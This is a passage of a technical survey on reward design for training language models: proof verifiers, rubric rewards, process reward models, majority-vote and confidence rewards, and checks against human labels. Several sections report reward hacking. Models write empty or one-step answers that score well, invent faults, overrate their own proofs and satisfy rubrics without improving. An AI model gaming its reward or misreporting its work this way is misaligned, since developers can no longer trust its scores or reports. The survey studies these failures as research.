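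QwQ-32B, which wrote GenPRM's training examples, scores 83.7 on the same test without further training. GenPRM's own 32-billion-parameter version scores 82.6 with eight votes. The training has produced a small judge that is slightly less accurate than its teacher but takes less compute to run, which is valuable when a reward has to score millions of attempts.

### A verifier whose criticisms are checked

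A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so the reward has to be based on the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample of the proofs, whose size they do not report. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

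The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then predict the expert's score. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ the verifier's, its reward was

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score gets full marks even if the faults it lists do not exist.

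Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. It also started from human grading, since experts had rated a set of the verifier's analyses on the same three-point scale. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

so a correct score with an invented fault now earns little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. The figure of 0.96 is the meta-verifier's own rating, however, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising it.

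The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that this model, when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same output, tended to declare it correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment *Z* as well as the proof *Y*:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

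Here *s* and *R<sub>Y</sub>* are both the verifier's score for the proof, and *s*′ is the score the model gives its own proof. If the verifier scores a proof 0, a well-argued self-assessment of 0 receives a reward of 0.24 and a self-assessment of 1 receives nothing. If the verifier scores it 0.5, an accurate self-assessment gives a total reward of 0.62, while a self-assessment of 1 gives at most 0.50. The full reward of 1 requires a correct proof and an accurate assessment of it, so the best strategy is to find and repair faults before finishing.

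As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new labels. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. The program discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

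Rejecting a proof if any one of several analyses finds an error helps catch subtle errors. If each analysis independently has a 20% chance of noticing a particular gap, at least one of 16 will notice it with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>16</sup>, or 97%, but a majority will do so less than 1% of the time. However, a single false alarm could cause a good proof to be rejected, so the reported faults need checking. Neither this rule nor a majority vote catches an error that no analysis notices.

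In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The final model, using a large amount of compute per problem, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Human experts graded those proofs, so the result does not depend on the verifier's scores. However, it does not show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

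### Rubrics for tasks without an answer key

Medical advice has no answer key, and a single mark out of ten leaves the judge to decide what matters. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one question, each of which the judge can check separately. Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o or o3-mini a question and a reference answer, and had it write between 7 and 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. If *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 when an answer meets criterion *j* and 0 when it does not, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the criterion's weight, the reward is

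$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. Pitfalls take a positive form, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the weight by avoiding them.

Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks about taking ibuprofen. A rubric might have these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
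| Suggests a safer painkiller (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains how the drugs interact (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Does not advise stopping warfarin (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.66** | **0.66** |

Answer A omits the warning the patient most needs, yet the weighted sum gives it the same reward as B. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, perhaps because the judge could treat a missing warning as decisive. The weighted sum is easier to inspect, since a developer can see which criterion lowered an answer's score.

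Several papers from 2026 keep the separate verdicts but combine them differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the problem that a policy can learn to meet easy criteria instead of a critical one. It groups criteria so that an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all of them. If the warning and the pitfall form a group with their combined weight of 1.9, A's reward falls to 0.34 and B's stays at 0.66. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents the rubric as a dependency graph and adjusts each criterion's score based on the criteria it depends on. A's credit for explaining the interaction could then depend on whether A mentions the danger.

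Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a statistical model from educational testing. In its standard form, the probability that an answer of quality θ meets criterion *j* is

$$P(c_j = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

where *b<sub>j</sub>* is the criterion's difficulty and *a<sub>j</sub>* is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The reward is an estimate of θ from the whole pattern of verdicts. If the bleeding warning separates the answers more sharply than the other criteria, B can score above A. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average over four test sets was 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, a modest gain for the extra machinery.

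Changing the weights is another option. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists versions in which designers set the weights, a model learns them from preferences, or a program adjusts them during training. It also notes that replacing yes-or-no verdicts with the judge's probabilities changes little, because a confident judge's probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.

The quality of the rubric matters as much as how the score is calculated. Using an overall rating in each case, Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained with physician-written rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench, while those trained with model-written rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%. Model-written rubrics produced without reference answers gave 32.0%. This is only 0.3 points above the 31.7% from rating responses against a reference answer, though Gunjal and colleagues say it significantly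 surpasses that method. Ratings with neither a rubric nor a reference answer gave 23.9%. Adding either one raised the score by about eight points, and using both raised it by 12. A single generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what a particular question required.

Each rubric is written once but applied to every attempt, so *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses a strong model to write the rubrics and a cheaper one to judge with them. To catch bad criteria, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several models draft a checklist for the same question and keeps the items that most of them mark as necessary. It then requires the reference answer to satisfy every essential item, because an item that the reference answer fails is either wrong or unnecessary.

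Rubrics can be useful even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method that penalises spurious steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is correct.

A policy can still learn to satisfy a fixed rubric without getting better at the task. In Motwani and colleagues' experiments on fiction, the reward from a fixed rubric rose almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the original model did not improve consistently. Their alternative uses pairwise comparisons and adds a criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The policy trained this way won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model on a fiction benchmark, while the one trained with the fixed rubric won 57.5%. Because the alternative introduces both pairwise comparisons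 and changing criteria, the gap can't be attributed to either one alone.

### Biases in the verdict

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. For a group of 16 attempts, this doubles the number of pairwise comparisons from 120 to 240.

Length can also influence the verdict. A longer answer may look more thorough, and a judge can miss more in a solution with many steps. Rahman and colleagues found that their PRM caught few of the errors in very long solutions. Scoring separate criteria is a partial remedy, because extra words don't raise the score unless they meet a criterion. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers, one approved by practitioners and the other a deliberately altered version of it. Giving the judge a rubric improved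 its accuracy at every model size, and smaller judges gained the most.

Judges may also favor text that resembles their own, which is especially a concern when one model is both policy and judge. The judge in *Rubric Curriculum RL* is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so a rising win rate could partly reflect a bias toward the model's own style. Motwani and colleagues checked for this by testing with other models and human readers as judges. The human readers preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Human readers are too slow to supply the reward, but they can check whether it still tracks quality.

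A judge's verdict on one step can also influence its verdicts on later steps. Khalifa and colleagues' judge became more likely to mark later steps wrong after it had marked one wrong. When generating training critiques, they prompted the model to stop at the first error, which removes the problem but leaves the later steps unlabelled.

Superficial cues can also sway a judge, as Li and colleagues note in their primer on reasoning data. They recommend publishing the judge's prompt, rubric and identity with the data so that others can check for this. Some judges give credit to empty or formulaic answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for this by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

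## Reading rewards from model probabilities and agreement

A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, and a program can collect those probabilities without asking the model to write a judgment. The program can also sample several answers to a question and count how many agree. Researchers have built rewards from both the probabilities and the level of agreement. Some of these rewards still use an answer key. Others use no information about which answers are right, and it isn't obvious how training on them could teach the policy anything.

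### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an outcome reward model that also yields step rewards. They start with two copies of a language model. One copy, π<sub>ref</sub>, stays fixed as a reference. The other, π<sub>φ</sub>, learns to make correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. The reward for a solution *y* is

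$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \beta = 0.05$$

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens. Adding up the tokens in step *t* gives that step's reward:

$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The result is an *implicit PRM*. Take the attempt at the baker's problem that counts bags for rolls she has already sold, with these made-up log-probabilities:

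| Step | Reference model | Trained model | Difference | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 36 rolls. | −6 | −4 | +2 | +0.10 |
| 2. 20 ÷ 4 = 5. | −9 | −15 | −6 | −0.30 |
| 3. So she needs 5 bags. | −4 | −8 | −4 | −0.20 |
| Whole solution | −19 | −27 | −8 | −0.40 |

The outcome label records only that 5 is the wrong answer. The second step gets the largest penalty if the model has learned from other solutions that similar steps tend to appear in wrong attempts.

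Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of the step rewards, *q<sub>t</sub>*, is a kind of value:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t\right]$$

The formula averages over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution, and the exponential gives most of the weight to the best ones. If half of the continuations have a reward of 1 and the rest 0, a plain average is 0.50, but this formula gives 0.97. The running total therefore lies between the average reward, which a soft label estimates, and the best reward, which a hard label approximates. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it could therefore be more accurate than either label.

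That doesn't follow, because the identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It requires only that each model's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1. For the same reason, the average of *r*(*y*) over the reference model's own solutions to a problem can never exceed zero, even if all of those solutions are correct. An implicit PRM can still rank several solutions to one problem, but its scores may be a poor guide to whether a single solution contains an error.

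Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, then used them to pick among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three policies. Average accuracy on MATH-500 was 50.4% after training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method for learning from preferences. It was 48.4% with cross-entropy on single solutions and 47.8% for a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels for the same data. The cross-entropy version took about 39 times less compute than the rollout version, but it beat majority voting only when the two were combined. Using the reference model's own probabilities, without further training, gave 45.8%.

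EurusPRM, an implicit PRM from some of the same researchers, did much worse at finding errors, scoring only about 31 on ProcessBench in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their own PRM trained on rollout labels scored 40.1, though its training data was different. Implicit PRMs are attractive because retraining them takes only new outcome labels. A method called PRIME uses this to keep one up to date while the policy trains.

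### Labels from the probability of the right answer

*Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain* (Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer key to label individual reasoning steps without rollouts. Let *I<sub>t</sub>*(*a*) be the log-probability that a model assigns to answer *a* immediately after step *t*. The *information gain* is how much the log-probability of the correct answer *a*\* has risen since before the first step, *I<sub>t</sub>*(*a*\*) − *I*<sub>0</sub>(*a*\*).

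This works for short answers but less well for programs, where one wrong token can ruin an otherwise correct answer. A line of reasoning can make the correct program more likely and a nearly identical wrong one more likely still. Royer and colleagues therefore sample many solutions, sort their answers into a correct set *C* and a wrong set *W*, and compare the likeliest member of each:

$$\text{Net}_t = \max_{a \in C} I_t(a) - \max_{a \in W} I_t(a), \qquad \text{gain}_t = \text{Net}_t - \text{Net}_0$$

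Suppose the model, before any steps, gives the correct answer, 4 bags, a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer, 16, a probability of 0.30. After "3 × 12 = 36", these become 0.40 and 0.20, so the net gain is ln(0.40/0.20) − ln(0.20/0.30) = 1.10. After "20 ÷ 4 = 5", the correct answer drops to 0.05 and the wrong answer 5 rises to 0.80, so the net gain falls to −2.37. A step gets the label 1 if the net gain is above a threshold, which Royer and colleagues set separately for mathematics, Python and SQL. Because they measure the gain from the start of the solution, a step that lowers it can still get a 1 if the net gain stays above the threshold.

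The model only has to read candidate answers, not write continuations. Royer and colleagues count 110 million tokens for their method, 820 million for OmegaPRM and 4.8 billion for Math-Shepherd. Their count excludes the tokens used to sample the solutions in *C* and *W*, although many of these solutions also serve as training data.

An 8-billion-parameter PRM trained on the net labels scored 73.2 on ProcessBench, against 70.1 with ordinary information gain. The step labels made little difference when picking the best of several solutions, where the PRM averaged 62.3% accuracy on seven benchmarks and an outcome reward model averaged 62.1%. On physics questions unlike the training data, the PRM scored 14.7% and the outcome reward model 10.4%. Royer and colleagues did not test the PRM in reinforcement learning.

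### Finding errors without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without the answer key as well. They insert a "+" after each step that they suppose to be correct and a "−" after the supposed first error, then read off the probabilities that a language model gives to these marks. If *j* is the supposed position of the first error, the score is

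$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of the "+" terms alone. Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 to the three steps of a solution. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.10, at step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and at step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. The probability of no error is the remaining 0.18.

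Gadetsky and colleagues add joint scoring to a judge that gives a one-character verdict. They place about 13 marked solutions one after another in the same input, so that the marks on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones, and average the scores. They then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM, built on the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model as the judge, to propose error positions with a high joint score. After training, the PRM assesses each solution separately.

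Joint scoring can reward inaccurate marks. If every solution in the batch has its first step marked wrong, or none has any step marked wrong, the pattern is easy to continue, so the score is high regardless of where the real errors are. Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when these two kinds of solution together make up more than about three-quarters of the batch, weighted by solution length. This suits their training data, the PRM800K solutions without the human labels, because most of those solutions end in a wrong answer. On a dataset where 90% of solutions were correct, the same penalty would lower the score for accurate marks. Human judgment also influenced the training data, since a PRM trained on human labels helped select the solutions for annotation.

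The unsupervised PRM averaged 48.4 across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same model scoring each solution separately. The gains were largest on the hardest problems. However, the baseline judge could not write reasoning before its verdict, and judges that can, such as GenPRM, score far higher.

In best-of-8 selection, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Eight other supervised PRMs fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely distinguishes the PRMs. Tree search guided by the unsupervised PRM beat majority voting by 6.9 points with 256 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The advantage shrank for larger policies, where voting is already strong.

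After reinforcement learning on the unsupervised PRM's scores alone, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on the three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training with an answer key. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 54.3% and 52.6%. The PRM trained on human labels failed as a reward for the 7B model within 50 updates because the model learned to write empty or meaningless responses that scored well.

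The unsupervised PRM also eventually failed with a third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to write one correct opening step and stop. For example, when asked for the parabola *y* = *x*² + *bx* + *c* through two given points, it wrote only that it would use the two points and received a score of 0.98. To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM by supervised learning on the unsupervised PRM's labels. With this PRM, the policy did not return to empty responses, although it put its whole solution into one long step. The difference therefore seems to come from the labels rather than from how the PRM learned them.

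### Voting as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does not use a reward model. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 answers to each question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward each attempt that matches it. They train on a benchmark's questions without its answers, then measure accuracy on the same questions.

Whether this helps depends on how often the most common answer is right. Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts, every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, and a coin toss settles ties:

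| Chance that one attempt is correct | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the vote is correct | 5% | 21% | 50% | 79% | 95% |

Majority voting usually rewards the correct answer if the model gets the question right more than half the time, and a wrong answer if less often. The update is equally strong in both cases. If ten of 16 attempts agree, GRPO gives each of the ten an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other six −1.29, whether or not the ten are correct.

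A policy can benefit from majority voting even if it is right much less than half the time, as long as its mistakes differ. If it is right 25% of the time and no two wrong answers coincide, the correct answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 94% of the time. If all the wrong answers are the same, the correct answer wins only 2% of the time. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the correct answer to a complex problem is often in the minority, so voting penalises it.

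Zuo and colleagues offer another reason why voting can work on hard problems. At the start of training on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the vote matched the true answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Most attempts were wrong in different ways, so they matched neither the voted answer nor the true one and correctly received 0. However, high accuracy doesn't guarantee useful rewards. Only about 13% of the policy's attempts were correct, so giving every attempt a 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught it nothing. When the vote is wrong, the few incorrect rewards go to the attempts that matter most, favouring the shared mistake and penalising any correct answer.

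The measured gains were still large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, close to the result of training on the real test answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71.2%. A model with this initial pattern is likely to be rambling or failing to present its answer properly. Almost any training that makes its responses shorter and more regular could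 therefore help.

### Rewarding confidence

A policy's confidence in its own tokens can serve as a reward even without a vote. *Entropy minimisation* rewards next-token distributions with low entropy *H*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. A method called Intuitor rewards *self-certainty*, the average distance of the policy's next-token distribution from the uniform distribution *U*:

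$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} H(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})), \qquad r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

If only two tokens are possible and the policy gives them equal probability, the entropy reward is −0.69 and the self-certainty reward is 0. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the rewards rise to −0.33 and 0.51, regardless of which token is correct.

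*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards of this general kind, including majority voting, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Early on, training on majority votes matched training with an answer key. After that, the model's attempts agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell.

The other rewards also failed eventually, in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and improves the average. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest. Tuning the temperature, batch size, number of attempts and penalty for drifting from the original model delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings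 failed after about 1,000 updates.

Training remained stable over 600 updates on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a few problems changes the policy only locally, which may be why TTRL did well on small benchmarks. The collapse on larger datasets seriously limits the original hope of learning from unlimited unlabelled questions.

He and colleagues also propose using the timing of the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with an answer key. The later the collapse happens under majority-vote training, the more the model tends to gain. Across seven models, this test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, and computing reward accuracy requires the key.

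### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the reward mattered by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five different rewards and measuring the change on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%.

| Reward | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Matches the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Matches the majority answer | +27.1 |
| Matches a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
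| Coin toss | +21.4 |
| Puts something in the answer box | +13.8 |

According to the formula in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model should learn nothing from rewards assigned by coin toss, because right and wrong answers get the same average reward. In experiments, such rewards either had no effect on most models outside the Qwen family or made them worse. The researchers who ran these experiments also reran TTRL on ten models and often found no gain outside that family. This conflicts with the improvements that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama and Mistral models.

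The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.90 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, so clipping only restricts decreases, whereas a token at 0.02 can reach either limit. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but with clipping the net effect favors tokens that were already likely.

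One likely habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python-style code in its reasoning without running it. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. If nothing else had changed, going from 65% to 90% would have raised accuracy by about 8 points, so the habit explains less than half of the gain from random rewards.

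Several replies suggest that the gains come from how the models were tested instead. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that a mismatched prompt format probably made the model's starting accuracy look too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

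*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters that its training datasets are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, though this does not rule out memorised test problems. It also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. Gupta and Joshi cite work that finds the clipping bias too small to carry a signal and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that the prompt matters, finding that under random rewards, an OLMo-2 model responded very differently to strings of random tokens depending on whether a mathematics instruction came with them. The paper argues that an instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

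Memorisation is the best-supported explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the answer-key reward clearly outperformed the others, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Clipping may account for some of the gain that memorisation doesn't explain. The unsupervised PRM's results are open to the same doubt, because Gadetsky and colleagues used it to train only Qwen2.5 policies. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement came from the PRM.

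### New information or a sharper policy

A vote contains more information than any single attempt, but all of it comes from the policy. He and colleagues prove what happens to one problem if the same answer keeps winning. When that answer has probability *p*, the best possible update raises it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 44% rises to 68%, 85% and then 94%. Real updates go only part of the way, but the policy still ends up giving that answer every time. This is *sharpening*: the policy becomes certain of what it already favoured, so it always solves the problem if the first vote was right and never does if it was wrong.

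He et al. saw much the same in practice when they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using an entropy reward. For 22 of them, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong. For two it changed from wrong to right, and for one it changed from right to wrong.

Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately could never beat the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. TTRL beat it, by more than 20 points in one experiment, because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one can change its answer to another. In He and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to solve two new problems after training on any of six others where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. Training on 32 problems with mostly wrong votes also improved results on two separate benchmarks. Since the votes cannot have taught the model those solutions,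 training more plausibly strengthened general habits, such as finishing an answer in the expected format, that helped wherever the model already leaned towards the right answer.

An outside check adds information more directly, and sometimes the policy itself can do the checking. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, so solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. He and colleagues had models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters judge their own solutions, and both became more accurate than with an entropy reward. The judgments became less reliable around update 200, as the policy began to exploit them, and then recovered. The smaller model succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

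## Checking automatic labels against human labels

Developers can compare automatic labels with human ones in several ways. They can have people label a sample of the automatically labeled steps and count how often the two kinds of label agree. They can also train one reward model on each kind of label and see which model finds more errors in solutions that experts have marked, or which picks better answers or trains a better policy. Labels that do well on one of these comparisons can do badly on another, so a claim that automatic labels match human ones means little unless readers know which comparison was used.

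### Agreement on individual steps

To check their ScalePRM labels, Rahman and colleagues annotated 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the automatic labels. Voted labels matched their annotations on 89% of steps, and single verdicts matched on 76%.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret when most steps are correct. If 75% of steps are correct, a program that marks every step correct will agree with a perfect annotator 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

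$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if the annotators and the judge assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If both mark 75% of steps as correct, *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. Agreement of 76% then gives a kappa of 0.36 and agreement of 89% gives 0.71, so on this assumption voting roughly doubles the agreement beyond chance.

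The 788 steps also carry less information than 788 separate problems would, because a judge that misreads a problem tends to mislabel several steps of the same solution. If the steps were independent, the margin of error on the 89% would be about two percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 between steps in the same solution, the sample is equivalent to about 205 independent steps, and the margin is about four points. Voting's advantage is much larger than either margin.

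Some of the remaining disagreement may come from annotators' errors. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, cite about 90% agreement between graders in competitions that mark each answer right or wrong. If the graders' errors are independent and equally common, each grader is right about 95% of the time, so even a flawless automatic labeller would match each grader on only about 95% of answers.

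People agree less when the material is harder and the grades are finer. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in 48 solutions to olympiad problems and had two experts grade them from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily. Every model tested scored below 0.70 against the human grades when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them. The solutions cover only six problems, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.76 is tentative, but the drop without the reference solution and marking scheme is more convincing.

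### Three sources of labels on two tests

The most informative experiment on training data is by Zhang and colleagues, who trained three PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model, one each on rollout, judge and human labels. Qwen2-Math-Instruct models wrote the solutions for the two automatically labeled sets. The rollout labels came from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, and the judge labels came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged every step. The human labels came from the 264,000 samples left in PRM800K after the researchers removed overlaps with the test problems.

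| | Rollout labels | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 860,000 | 860,000 | 264,000 |
| ProcessBench, GSM8K part | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| ProcessBench, MATH part | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench part | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH part | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| **ProcessBench average** | **40.1** | **46.5** | **56.5** |
| **Best of 8, average accuracy (%)** | **65.9** | **65.3** | **64.9** |

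The PRM trained on rollout labels was the best at finding errors in solutions to grade-school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. On the OlympiadBench part, it located the error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of sound ones. False negatives in the labels would produce this pattern by training the PRM to reject correct steps whenever a problem looks hard. The PRM trained on judge labels was too lenient, accepting 97.1% of sound solutions but locating the error in only 24.7% of flawed ones. The PRM trained on human labels accepted 87.3% of sound solutions and located the error in 35.7% of flawed ones.

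The order reversed when the PRMs picked one of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. This result is much weaker than the ProcessBench one because the best and worst PRMs differ by only one point on average across seven benchmarks. More than two-thirds of that difference comes from Minerva Math alone, where the PRM trained on rollout labels scored 41.9% and the one trained on human labels scored 37.1%. All three PRMs scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2%, while a perfect selector would have reached 74.7%.

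### Why best-of-N can favour the worse error-finder

Best-of-N counts a choice as correct if its final answer matches the key, even if the reasoning is wrong. Suppose seven of eight attempts at the baker's problem answer 5 or 16 bags, and the eighth miscounts the remaining rolls as 14, divides by 4 and rounds up to the correct answer of 4 bags. A PRM that detects the miscount may select one of the seven wrong answers instead, and so score lower than a PRM that misses it.

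The better error-finder is penalized this way only when the group contains no sound solution it could pick instead. That should happen mostly on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues had people read a random sample of solutions with correct answers, and flawed reasoning was indeed more common on harder benchmarks.

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels located the wrong step in 38.2% of them, averaged over the four parts of the test. The same model trained on Math-Shepherd's public rollout labels located it in 3.8%. Best-of-N evaluation scores only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize a PRM for missing these errors and gives developers no reason to fix the problem.

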